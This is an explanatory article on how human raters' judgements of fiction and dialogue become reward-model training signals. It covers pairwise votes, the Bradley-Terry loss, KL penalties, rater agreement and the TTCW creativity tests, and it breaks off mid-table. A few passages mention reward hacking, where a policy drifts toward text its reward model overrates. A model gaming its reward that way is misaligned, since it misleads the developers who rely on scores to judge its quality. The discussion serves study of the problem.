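# How human raters judge creative writing and dialogue, and how their ratings train reward models

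## How does a judgement about a text become a training signal?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's opinions of what it writes. A developer pays raters to choose between responses, trains a second model to predict their choices, and uses its predictions to adjust the language model. The second model is called the *reward model* because its output serves as the reward in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trying things and having the results scored. The language model being adjusted is called the *policy*. RLHF became widely known with ChatGPT, and it strongly influences how chatbots sound. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits RLHF mostly with teaching style and preferences that are hard to quantify, and only secondarily with adding new abilities.

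Developers can now train language models for many tasks without human raters. A program can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or run tests on a piece of code. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes such automatic checks as the current standard, one that holds up under much longer training than a reward model does. Fiction has no correct answer to check against. Lambert illustrates this with two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish, which he asks the reader to rank. If the prompt also demands that every sentence start with the letter g, a few lines of code can check whether a poem follows that rule, but not whether it is any good. Conversation presents the same problem. When a user is panicking about tomorrow's presentation, a brisk reply and a warm one may contain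 the same advice, and automatic tests can't determine which is better.

A developer could write a list of what makes writing good, called a rubric, and have a model check each text against it. Baldo and colleagues object that a rubric rewards only what its writers thought to include, while a model that learns from people's choices can learn qualities nobody managed to put into words. That seems right, but such a model can also learn habits of choice that nobody would defend if they saw them written out.

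The method started with simulated robots and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of clips one to two seconds long and asked which was better. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task nobody had a formula for scoring. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied the method to text, using about 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries from their small feedback-trained model to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human-written summaries. OpenAI then used the method to train InstructGPT to follow instructions of all kinds, and later to train ChatGPT.

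### Two openings and three raters

Suppose a prompt asks for the opening of a story about a man who inherits his brother's dog, and the policy writes two. Opening A begins at the vet's counter, where the man has to admit he doesn't know the dog's name. Opening B begins at the funeral, with a long paragraph about rain. Three raters read both. Ines and Tom pick A, and Ruth picks B.

Each of those choices is a *pairwise comparison*. The developer's dataset now holds the prompt, the two texts and three votes, but not the reasons for the votes. For example, Tom may have picked A because it was shorter.

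Raters could instead give each text an absolute score, say from 1 to 5. Ines gives A a 4 and B a 3. Tom, who is hard to please, gives them 2 and 1. Ruth, who likes most things, gives them 4 and 5. The order within each rater's scores matches the votes, but the numbers reflect how strict or generous Tom and Ruth are more than the quality of the dog story. If the developer had sent A only to Tom and B only to Ruth, B would have won by 5 to 2. Comparisons avoid this problem because each rater judges both texts by the same standard. Christiano and colleagues also found that comparisons were easier for people to give in some domains, and just as useful for learning what people prefer.

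As a compromise between the two, many developers ask raters how much better the chosen response is, on a scale of five or eight steps. According to Lambert, they usually discard this extra information before training and keep only which response won. Meta used the strength of the preference when training Llama 2, requiring a wider gap between the two responses' scores when raters strongly preferred one, but dropped this for Llama 3 when the gains shrank.

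A comparison shows which of two openings a rater prefers, but not whether either is any good. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) treats this as a serious defect for writing, because raters who must choose between two bad paragraphs, with no way to reject both, don't teach a model to write well. Lambert is less concerned, and says a model can learn from a well-labelled pair even when both answers are wrong. These positions are compatible, since a vote between two bad openings shows which is better but not how far it is from a good one. Chakrabarty and colleagues get around the problem by using pairs in which one paragraph is a professional writer's edit of the other, and each version has a score from 1 to 10.

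### From votes to a score

To turn votes into numbers, most developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each text gets a score r, and the chance that a rater prefers one text to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The sigmoid converts any number into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points estimates how often one beats the other.

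Training consists of adjusting the scores until the formula fits the votes. The measure of misfit, the *loss*, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the model scores opening A one point above B and a rater picks A, the loss is 0.31. If the rater picks B, it is 1.31. Here is what happens with all three votes at various gaps:

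| Gap r(A) − r(B) | Predicted share for A | Loss from a vote for A | Loss from a vote for B | Average over Ines, Tom and Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.41 | 60% | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| 0.69 | 67% | 0.41 | 1.10 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 | 1.05 |

Without Ruth's vote, the loss would keep falling however wide the gap grew. Her vote means that the average loss is lowest at a gap of 0.69, where the model predicts that two raters in three will choose A. (If a larger panel split 60 to 40, the minimum would be at a gap of 0.41.) Even at 0.69, the model can match only two of the three votes. A later section discusses this limit, called the accuracy ceiling.

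The gap between two texts' scores therefore measures how lopsided the vote is, not how much better one text is. If two openings are identical except for a typo in one, nearly everyone will prefer the corrected version, so the gap is large. If 60% of readers love a strange piece and 40% can't stand it, the gap is 0.41. This measure is built into the formula, and it is a fairly consequential choice for fiction.

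In practice, a single model computes the scores for both openings, rather than each score being fitted as a free number. The standard reward model is a language model with a small extra layer at the end, which converts the model's internal state at the last word into a single number. Training changes the weights of the whole network, so Tom's vote on the dog story also shifts the scores of stories he will never read, which is the purpose of training the model. Developers, as Lambert reports, usually go through the data only once because a network this large can memorise the votes.

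The scores have no natural zero. Adding 100 to the scores of both openings leaves every prediction the same, so a score of 4.2 means nothing on its own. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes reward-model training as logistic regression on differences. It concludes that developers should judge a reward model by how well it predicts fresh comparisons, by whether texts it gives a 73% chance of being preferred are preferred 73% of the time, and by what happens to a policy trained on it. Stiennon and colleagues made their scores easier to read by shifting them so that human-written summaries averaged zero.

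The formula also assumes things about people that aren't quite true. If most raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce the pattern. The formula also predicts almost no mistakes when one text is far better than the other, but a tired rater can click the wrong button on any pair. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that one response in ten was random, which lowers the prediction at a score gap of 1 from 73% to about 71% and caps all predictions at 95%.

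### Three kinds of automatic judge

The model just described, which outputs only one number, is a *scalar reward model*. It runs quickly and learns from raters' choices, but it doesn't show a developer why opening A scored 0.69 above opening B.

An *LLM judge* needs no further training. The developer gives a general language model the prompt, both openings and some instructions, and asks for a verdict. Lambert reproduces a well-known set of instructions from the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench. They tell the model to act as an impartial judge, to consider creativity as one of six criteria, alongside helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and level of detail, to ignore the length and order of the responses, and to finish with A, B or a tie. Ines, Tom and Ruth play no part, so any taste the verdict reflects comes from the judge model's earlier training and the wording of the instructions.

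A *generative reward model* sits between the two. Like an LLM judge, it writes out its verdict, often after writing out its reasoning, but a developer has trained it specifically for judging. Lambert discusses generative reward models and LLM judges under a single heading, and many papers use the names interchangeably. The difference matters here because only the trained version has learned from particular raters.

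Chakrabarty and colleagues used all three kinds of model to judge the quality of prose. They trained a small model to output a score from 1 to 10, trained a much larger one to write its judgement as text (in some versions with a rationale), and prompted general models such as GPT-4o without training them for the task. Lambert reports that generative reward models tend to score lower than scalar ones on standard tests. Developers can inspect the reasons a generative model writes, but a persuasive paragraph about pacing and imagery doesn't prove that the model based its judgement on them.

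### What the developer does with the score

The simplest use of a reward model is *best-of-N*. The policy writes N responses, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the top one. If the policy writes four new openings for the dog story and they score 0.2, 1.1, −0.4 and 0.7, best-of-4 returns the second. This doesn't change the policy, so it will keep writing the same sort of openings. If the developer then trains the policy on the winners, the procedure becomes rejection sampling, for which Lambert gives 10 to 30 responses per prompt as a common range.

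Reinforcement learning changes the policy directly. In the version that Baldo and colleagues use, the policy generates a group of responses to each prompt, and each response gets an *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's average reward.

advantage of response i = r(i) − average of r over the group

The four openings average 0.4, so their advantages are −0.2, +0.7, −0.8 and +0.3. The training step makes the second and fourth openings more likely and the other two less likely, in proportion to their advantages. The reward model's scores have no fixed zero point, but this doesn't affect the advantages, which depend only on differences within the group. The signal is coarse because every word of an opening gets the same advantage, so a wonderful last sentence in the third opening becomes less likely along with the rest of it.

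The original form of this method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Baldo and colleagues omit this step, which makes sense for writing. If four openings score 0.40, 0.41, 0.39 and 0.40, they are nearly tied, but after the division the second gets an advantage of 1.4, larger than the 1.2 that the clear winner of the earlier group would get. The reward model predicts that raters would split almost evenly between openings with such close scores, so the division gives the least certain preferences some of the strongest effects on training.

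Developers want an automatic judge because training produces more text than human raters can practically read. In their creative-writing experiment, Baldo and colleagues ran 200 training steps with 512 stories in each, for a total of 102,400 stories in one modest training run.

Developers also subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Stiennon and colleagues write the full reward as:

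R = r − β × log(probability of the text under the policy / its probability under the starting model)

Suppose β is 0.1, and the policy has become 20 times as likely as the starting model to produce the opening that scored 1.1. The logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the penalty is 0.3 and the reward falls to 0.8. (The average of this logarithm over the policy's own texts is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, so the penalty is usually called the "KL penalty".) Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to stop the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and to keep its texts similar to those the reward model was trained on. Similarly, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue that reward hacking begins when strong optimisation leads a policy to produce texts unlike any that the raters judged, for which a high score may no longer indicate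 quality.

How much variety survives depends heavily on β. Lambert derives the optimal policy under this reward, which produces each text with a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(r/β). If the starting model was equally likely to write either of the original two openings, whose rewards differ by 0.69, the optimal policy at β = 1 writes A twice as often as B, the same ratio as the votes of Ines, Tom and Ruth. At β = 0.1 it writes A about a thousand times as often, so the funeral opening, which one reader in three preferred, almost disappears. Real training runs move towards this optimum but stop well short of it.

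### Measuring how far raters agree

Because training depends on the votes, a developer needs to know how consistent they are. The natural measure is raw agreement, which is how often two raters who judged the same pairs made the same choice. But two people who never read the texts would also agree fairly often.

*Kappa* corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement that chance would produce, given how often each rater picks each option:

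kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Suppose Ines and Tom agree on 80 of their 100 pairs, and each picks A half the time. By chance they would both pick A on 25 pairs and both pick B on another 25, so chance agreement is 50%. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.6.

Now suppose they again agree on 80 pairs, but each of them picks A 80% of the time, perhaps because A is always the newer model's text. By chance alone, they would both pick A on 64 pairs and both pick B on 4, for 68% agreement. Kappa drops to (0.80 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 0.38. Most of the agreement now comes from a shared habit of picking A, and there is much less evidence than before that the two can tell when B is better.

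For panels of more than two raters, researchers use Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha. Krippendorff's alpha also works when some ratings are missing, and it can treat ratings of 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5.

Rater agreement and score gaps are two ways of summarising the same votes. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a score gap of 1 in favour of text A means that 73% of raters choose A. The chance that two randomly chosen raters agree is then 0.73² + 0.27², or about 61%. If every pair in a dataset had a gap of 1, and the labels A and B were assigned by coin toss, kappa would be about 0.2. A low kappa is therefore compatible with a real majority preference.

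Stiennon and colleagues trained their raters, answered their questions in a shared chat room and checked their judgements throughout the project. The raters agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons between summaries. The researchers agreed with one another on 73%, a difference within the margin of error. If each side picked the first summary about half the time, those figures correspond to kappas of about 0.54 and 0.46. Raters can check a summary against the original text, which they can't do with the opening of a story.

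## What are raters of creative writing asked to judge?

Raters who are asked only which story is better have to use their own idea of good writing. One remedy is to divide that judgment into smaller questions that different people can answer about the same text.

*Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Torrance Test of Creative Writing (TTCW), in which raters judge a short story by answering 14 yes/no questions. The story's score is the number of yes answers.

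### From a test of thinking to a test of stories

The psychologist Ellis Paul Torrance published tests in 1966 to measure how creatively a person thinks. A test-taker might have to list unusual uses for an everyday object. The examiner looks at how many meaningful ideas the person had (fluency), how many different kinds of idea (flexibility), how rare they were (originality) and how much detail they contained (elaboration). This method doesn't work on a finished story, because the story doesn't show the ideas its writer considered and rejected.

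Chakrabarty and colleagues kept the four headings and let writers decide what each should mean for fiction. Eight people, mostly teachers and students of creative writing, proposed measures under each heading and then revised them with a *New Yorker* story in front of them. The researchers sorted the resulting 126 proposals into 14 groups and took one question from each.

The headings changed meaning on the way. Torrance's fluency is a count of ideas, while fluency in the TTCW covers things like pacing and endings, which have little to do with quantity. The four old words now serve mainly as labels for a list of things that fiction teachers look for. Here is the list, with the share of expert judgements that were a yes for each source of stories, and the experts' agreement:

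| Heading | Test, with its question in short | *New Yorker* | GPT-4 | Claude 1.3 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Coherence: do the parts form a unified whole? | 92% | 33% | 56% | 0.27 |
| Fluency | Pacing: does the handling of time feel balanced? | 94% | 53% | 61% | 0.39 |
| Fluency | Scene and exposition: is the balance between them right? | 92% | 50% | 58% | 0.27 |
| Fluency | Literary devices: is the use of metaphor, idiom or allusion sophisticated? | 89% | 36% | 14% | 0.37 |
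| Fluency | Ending: does it feel earned? | 92% | 19% | 33% | 0.48 |
| Flexibility | Emotional flexibility: do inner life and outward action balance? | 92% | 19% | 36% | 0.32 |
| Flexibility | Perspective: are diverse viewpoints convincing, even unlikeable ones? | 72% | 17% | 19% | 0.44 |
| Flexibility | Structure: are the turns both surprising and appropriate? | 89% | 19% | 31% | 0.39 |
| Originality | Form: is the form original? | 64% | 8% | 0% | 0.41 |
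| Originality | Thought: is the story free of clichés? | 92% | 44% | 19% | 0.40 |
| Originality | Theme: will an average reader get a new idea from it? | 75% | 19% | 11% | 0.66 |
| Elaboration | World-building: is the setting believable to the senses? | 94% | 42% | 58% | 0.33 |
| Elaboration | Characters: is each one as complex as the story needs? | 61% | 17% | 17% | 0.31 |
| Elaboration | Rhetorical complexity: is there subtext under the surface? | 89% | 11% | 6% | 0.66 |

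Raters saw longer versions of these questions. For world-building, the full question is "Does the writer make the fictional world believable at the sensory level?", and raters are first told to look for colours, sounds, textures, flavours and smells. The question about endings came from a lecturer who wanted to know whether the writer had stopped because the piece had reached a real ending or because of fatigue. For rhetorical complexity, the researchers' example is Hemingway's "Hills Like White Elephants", in which a couple discuss an abortion without naming it. The dog story might earn a yes on this question because the man doesn't know the name of his brother's dog, and a reader can infer from this how little the brothers talked. Raters also had to justify every answer in a few sentences.

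### Twelve plots, four versions of each

The researchers took 12 *New Yorker* stories of roughly 1,000 to 2,400 words, by writers including Haruki Murakami and Annie Ernaux. They summarized each plot in one sentence, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each wrote a story from it. The models' drafts tended to be too short, so the researchers had the models expand them to within 200 words of the original, because a difference in length might have decided the result.

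Ten new experts then judged the 48 stories without knowing who wrote them, with three judging each story. They had backgrounds in writing, as university teachers, literary agents or writers with master's degrees. Judging a set of four stories took up to two and a half hours and paid $80.

The *New Yorker* stories passed 84.7% of the tests, or about 12 of the 14. Stories by Claude 1.3 passed 30.0%, those by GPT-4 27.9% and those by GPT-3.5 8.7%. The experts ranked the four stories at the end of each set, and put the professional one first 89% of the time. But no test got a yes for every professional story, and the experts found their characters adequate in only 61% of judgements, so a single no doesn't mean a story is bad.

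The experts agreed moderately on individual tests, with an average kappa of 0.41. They agreed most about subtext and new ideas. Coherence tied for the lowest agreement, although it sounds like one of the more objective questions. The experts' total scores matched better, with a correlation of 0.69. Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that the tests work best as a set and recommend that one expert answer all 14 about a given story.

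That 0.69 correlation probably makes the method look better than it is. The collection contains only celebrated fiction and 2023 model output, with nothing in between, and any two raters who can tell those apart will produce totals that correlate. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025), a study of why evaluations of AI fiction conflict, lists the lack of casual or mid-level human writing as a limitation of this dataset and says that the choice of elite stories may exaggerate the gap. Chakrabarty and colleagues considered adding amateur stories, but found "amateur" hard to define and worried that people recruited online would have a chatbot write them.

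The same three models also judged all 48 stories by answering the 14 questions, and were told to list the relevant evidence before deciding. Their agreement with the majority vote of the three experts was at chance level, with average kappas of 0.02 for GPT-3.5, 0.04 for GPT-4 and −0.01 for Claude.

### What later studies found with the same tests

All three models are long out of date, so these pass rates don't describe current ones. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports a competition in which writers and newer models imitated acclaimed authors. Expert judges preferred the human text 82.7% of the time when the researchers only prompted the models, but preferred the AI text 62% of the time after the researchers fine-tuned the models on an author's complete works.

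*NarrativeLoom* (2026) uses the 14 tests again, with four experts from film, journalism and writing as judges. People wrote stories with GPT-4o through an ordinary chatbot and through a tool that offered several continuations at each step. The experts judged 20 pairs of these stories. The chatbot stories passed 5.0 tests on average, and the tool's stories passed 9.7. Originality remained the weakest category, at 1.07 out of 3 even for the tool's stories. These figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2023, because people chose and edited text throughout, and the tool's stories were about twice as long as the chatbot's across the wider study.

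Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Creativity Evaluation for Large Language Models*, tried to run the tests with LLM judges instead of people. The judges compared each model-written story with its *New Yorker* original on a five-level scale. The best judge agreed with the experts on the order of 75% of pairs of model stories, up from 64% with the original prompts. But twelve plots and three models make only 36 pairs, so the improvement is about four pairs. The researchers had also searched for the pass mark that best matched the experts' judgments.

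*CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) was stricter, keeping a test only if the experts' kappa was at least 0.4 and an LLM judge could replace an expert within a set margin. Five of the 14 tests met both criteria: the ending, perspective and the three originality tests. Rhetorical complexity was dropped although it tied for the highest agreement among experts, so the LLM judge must have failed on it. A policy trained on the remaining five tests would not be rewarded for subtext.

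*When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (2026) uses no human judgement. It trains reviewer models to score the 14 tests by imitating another model, and notes that none of its measures reflects agreement with people. None of these studies had human experts apply the tests to stories that a recent model wrote alone, so they give no newer figure to replace the 30% from 2023.

### What each format keeps and throws away

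Yes/no tests show a developer which part of a story to fix, such as the ending if three experts reject only that. But the tests are slow, taking about half an hour and costing about $20 per story. They also don't record how well a story passes, so a setting with two good details and an extremely vivid setting both get a yes. Chakrabarty and colleagues defend using yes/no answers by citing a 1971 finding that the number of points on a rating scale affects neither its reliability nor its validity.

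Described score levels restore some of that degree. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), whose raters judged explanations rather than stories, supplies a description for each band of a seven-point scale. On coverage, for example, the lowest band is for explanations that miss the most critical points. The bands run 1–3, 3–5 and 5–7, so a score of 3 could mean either "very bad" or "OK, but not good enough". Writing such descriptions for fiction is harder still, since someone has to put into words what separates middling subtext from good subtext. (WritingPreferenceBench, a set of paired creative texts that a later section discusses, uses four levels.)

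Rating scales are also the most common format. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, found them in 82 of 147 studies. It also lists the standard objections: raters find the scales unintuitive, agreement between raters is low, and most statistics don't suit the scores. Averaging, for example, assumes that the step from 2 to 3 is as big as the step from 4 to 5, but raters aren't told to treat the steps as equal.

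Correcting for strict raters like Tom is possible but not simple, because a low average can also mean that a rater happened to get bad images. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) found some raters whose average scores were far from everyone else's. When the researchers adjusted for the images and then looked for bias, some raters still stood out.

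A forced choice between two stories takes seconds to record and avoids the problem that some raters are stricter than others, but it doesn't record the rater's reasons or how good either story is. In the *NarrativeLoom* study, the experts also picked the better story in each pair, and chose the new tool's story 38 times out of 40. The new tool's stories passed about ten tests and the others about five, but the votes would look the same if they had passed five and two.

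Ranking several texts at once takes fewer readings than comparing them in separate pairs. Ranking four stories yields six pairwise comparisons from four readings, and the result can't contain a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019), the report on a competition to turn structured data into sentences, adopted a rank-based method partly because it had made human ratings significantly more consistent. Unlike those sentences, stories are too long to fit side by side on a screen. Chakrabarty and colleagues encouraged their experts to finish each set within 24 hours so that they would still remember all four stories when ranking them.

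Free written critique is the best way to find qualities that the other formats missed. The TTCW question about literary devices is worded as if more were better, but the experts' explanations show that the stories they passed tended to use such devices sparingly. Two experts also mentioned consistent voice and diction, which none of the 14 tests covers. Researchers seldom collect comments like these. *RoFT* (2020) cites a 2019 count in which fewer than 3% of recent papers on text generation had done so.

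A reward model learns from votes or numbers, so someone has to convert written feedback into one or the other. Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, study what makes a critique useful. They took 1,920 model-written critiques that people had rated on three points: whether the critique found the story's biggest problem, whether it was specific to that story, and whether following it would improve the story. They trained a scalar reward model for each point. The models' scores correlated with people's ratings at 0.87 for specificity, 0.65 for improvement and 0.54 for finding the biggest problem. Recognizing a story's biggest problem seems to be the hardest of the three to learn. An editor's rewrite conveys that judgement more directly, and a later section covers edits as a form of rating.

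### Whose weights?

The TTCW divides quality into elements of craft, as a writing teacher would. Developers of general chatbots use broader dimensions because the same raters also judge responses about subjects such as recipes and tax advice. Nvidia's HelpSteer dataset, for example, has scores for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. In *Elephant in the Room* (2024), three postgraduates compared responses on helpfulness and harmlessness, and considered accuracy, completeness and fluency only if the two responses were roughly equal. The researchers expected each item to take 20 seconds.

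These general dimensions become vague when applied to fiction. Opening B's long paragraph about rain is verbose if the rain adds nothing to the story, but well paced if the reader needs time to take in the funeral. The general dimensions do, however, cover whether a story follows the prompt, which none of the 14 TTCW craft questions does. A superb story about a cat could get full marks on the TTCW even if the user asked for one about a dog.

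Either kind of list leaves the developer with several numbers and a need for one. Suppose the policy finishes two versions of the dog story. Version A is clear and orderly and ends just as everyone expects. Version B mixes the man's memories with the dog's and is hard to follow. A rater scores both from 1 to 5, and two customers attach their own weights:

| Criterion | Version A | Version B | Literary magazine's weight | Children's reading app's weight |
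|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 2 | 5 | 40% | 10% |
| Characterisation | 3 | 4 | 30% | 20% |
| Language | 4 | 3 | 20% | 20% |
| Coherence | 5 | 2 | 10% | 50% |
| Plain total | 14 | 14 | | |

The unweighted totals are equal. With the magazine's weights, B wins by 4.0 to 3.0, and with the app's weights, A wins by 4.1 to 2.9. If the developer instead rejects anything that scores below 3 on any criterion, neither passes. The rater read the same text each time, so the results differ because of a decision about whom the story is for.

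Leaving scores unweighted is also a choice about how much each criterion counts. Five of the 14 TTCW tests fall under fluency and three under originality, so a plain count gives fluency 36% of the total and originality 21%, only because the experts' proposals happened to cluster that way. Stahl and colleagues average their three scores equally, although they found that actionable suggestions increased people's preference for a critique the most. Equal weights also don't guarantee equal influence. If nearly every story gets a 4 or 5 for coherence while originality ranges from 1 to 5, differences in originality will determine most comparisons.

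How much the method of combining scores matters depends on how close the texts are in quality. Hou and colleagues used four methods to rank 17 models on tasks that included writing, mathematics and coding. The top eight stayed the same, but models in the middle moved by up to five places.

In a forced choice, each rater still weights the criteria in her own way without stating the weights, and the reward model learns some blend of them. One way to reveal the weights is to collect scores on separate criteria together with an overall verdict, and then work out which weights best reproduce the verdicts. *CLIN* (2026), which adapts three of Torrance's headings to short Persian literary texts, distinguishes structured from holistic evaluation in this way.

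### Do raters keep the dimensions apart?

All of this assumes that a score for pacing measures pacing, which may not be true because of the *halo effect*, the tendency of an overall impression to colour every particular judgement. A rater who loves the scene at the vet's counter may rate its metaphors as sophisticated and its pacing as balanced without examining either closely.

*Repairing the Cracked Foundation* lists known distortions in human evaluation, including correlations between criteria that shouldn't be correlated. It also reports that scores on different criteria become less correlated when raters judge each one in a separate task. This is fairly good evidence of a halo effect, because only the procedure changes and the texts stay the same, but it comes from generated text in general, not stories. The sentence-writing competition used separate tasks. Crowd workers judged naturalness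 without seeing the source data, so a factual error couldn't lower the naturalness score.

The evidence for fiction is more ambiguous. Chakrabarty and colleagues didn't measure how much their tests overlap, but they thought some overlap was very likely, and one of their experts noticed it too. The tests for pacing and for the balance of scene and exposition have almost identical pass rates for every source of stories. That could be a halo effect, or the two tests could cover nearly the same thing, since a writer who summarises too much will usually get the pacing wrong as well.

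But the experts evidently judged some things separately, so a halo can't explain everything in the table. Claude 1.3 was well ahead of GPT-4 on coherence, 56% to 33%, and well behind on literary devices, 14% to 36%. If a general impression had determined every answer, the same model should have led throughout.

If there was a halo effect in that study, it most likely came from the experts' suspicions about who wrote each story. They attributed more than 80% of the GPT stories to AI, and several mentioned recurring phrases such as "inky darkness". An expert who spots one on the first page may well answer the remaining questions more harshly. Chakrabarty and colleagues believe the experts recognised AI by its weak execution rather than by superficial cues. Their design can't show which explanation is right, because the same person answered every question about a story.

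Having one expert answer all 14 questions makes the totals more reproducible, but some of that consistency may come from the expert's overall impression influencing each answer. Using a different rater for each question would separate the dimensions more cleanly but cost several times as much. This halo effect does limited harm if the developer wants a single reward, since that is roughly an overall impression anyway. It's a serious problem if the developer wants to reweight the criteria later, as the magazine and the reading app would, because reweighting has no effect when all four scores reflect the same impression.

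### Choosing between two bad stories

The TTCW study gives some support to Lambert's view that a reward model can learn from a choice between two poor texts. Claude 1.3 and GPT-4 passed almost the same share of tests, yet the experts ranked Claude's story second in its group nearly twice as often as GPT-4's. Both models' stories failed on subtext about nine times in ten, so the yes/no answers could hardly separate them, though the ranking could. Li and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in their method. If every story is far worse than the *New Yorker* original, the judge marks them all "significantly worse" and can't rank them.

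Such comparisons also matter early in training, when the policy's outputs are all poor and the reward model has to identify the least poor.

Ratings become less informative when raters see no real difference between two responses. They then either guess, which adds noise, or decide based on something minor. Under the instructions in *Elephant in the Room*, raters would choose between two equally harmless and equally unhelpful stories by comparing their accuracy, completeness and fluency. Accuracy hardly applies to fiction, so a reward model would learn from such pairs that completeness and fluency make a story better.

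The larger risk comes when the policy improves, because a reward model trained only on bad stories then has to extrapolate to good ones. If raters have only chosen cliché over incoherence, their votes don't show what they would prefer to cliché. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* reports that automatic metrics trained on ratings of older models' text don't always work well on text from newer ones. A developer can reduce the risk by including a professional story in each set, as Chakrabarty and colleagues did, or by asking raters one yes/no question after the vote, such as whether they would have kept reading the winner.

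## Do professional raters judge writing differently from ordinary readers?

Most researchers who evaluate machine-written text collect ratings from crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online. Chakrabarty and colleagues hired professionals for the TTCW instead, citing earlier studies in which crowd workers struggled to tell a model's story from a person's.

Professionals judge writing differently from ordinary readers. In the style-imitation contest from the previous section, experts preferred the AI text only after fine-tuning, while general readers thought it was better written both before and after.

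### Who counts as a professional?

Researchers use the words "professional" and "expert" for people with very different qualifications.

Editors, literary agents and critics count as professional raters because they judge writing for a living, and editors and agents also choose what to publish or sell. The TTCW panel included literary agents. Chakrabarty and colleagues also describe a study of AI screenplays in which the 15 judges had worked as writers, actors, directors or producers in film, television or theatre.

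*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) used 28 writers as experts. Chakrabarty and Dhillon report in a companion paper that 27 of them had completed or were still taking a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), which American universities treat as the highest degree in creative writing and accept as a qualification for teaching it. The other had a PhD in English. Almost all had published fiction in literary magazines.

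The teachers who served as raters in the best-known studies of machine-written stories taught English as a second language. Marking students' work makes them good at spotting faulty grammar and muddled logic, but it's less clear that this helps them choose between two competent stories.

Staff at rating companies qualify by training for the task. Their employer teaches them a rubric and checks their answers, much as Stiennon and colleagues did with their summary raters, and they may have no background in writing. Their agreement with each other partly shows how well they learned the rubric.

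*Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2024) used two psychology graduate students with creative writing experience as expert raters. The paper cites research suggesting that such "quasi-experts" are about as reliable as full experts.

### One set of texts, two verdicts

The 28 writers in the "Readers Prefer" study also wrote the human passages that were compared with the AI ones. Each passage was up to 450 words long and imitated one of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang, Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. For each author, the writers received 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the style and a detailed summary of a real passage to recreate. The Ottessa Moshfegh passage, for example, is the end of *My Year of Rest and Relaxation*, where the narrator watches footage of a woman falling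 from the North Tower and thinks of her lost friend. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions.

In a second condition, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors, using the author's complete works. They cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o summarise each passage, and trained each copy to turn the summaries back into the author's prose. They left the passage that the copy would later have to recreate out of its training data. GPT-4o then corrected any mistakes of grammar or logic in the output.

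Readers saw a human excerpt and an AI excerpt without knowing which was which. For some pairs they chose the better-written one, and for others the one closer to the author's style, with the original passage alongside. Three of the experts judged each pair, and none judged a pair that included their own work. Each pair was also judged by general readers, 19 for quality and 21 for style. The 516 general readers came from the recruitment site Prolific. All had college degrees and were native-born residents of the United States or Britain, so they were better educated than the general public. The two groups made 10,920 judgements, half of them about quality.

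Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread as ratios of votes. The odds of an event are the number of times it happens for each time it doesn't. If readers choose the AI text in 70 comparisons out of 100, the odds of choosing the AI text are 70 to 30, or 2.33, and the odds of choosing the human text are 30 to 70, or 0.43. The odds ratio is the first number divided by the second, about 5.4, even though the AI text got only 2.33 times as many votes. A ratio of 1 means readers had no preference, and a ratio below 1 means they preferred the human text.

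| Readers | AI text | Quality: odds ratio | Quality: share choosing AI | Quality: kappa | Style: odds ratio | Style: share choosing AI | Style: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Prompted | 0.13 | 27% | 0.41 | 0.16 | 29% | 0.58 |
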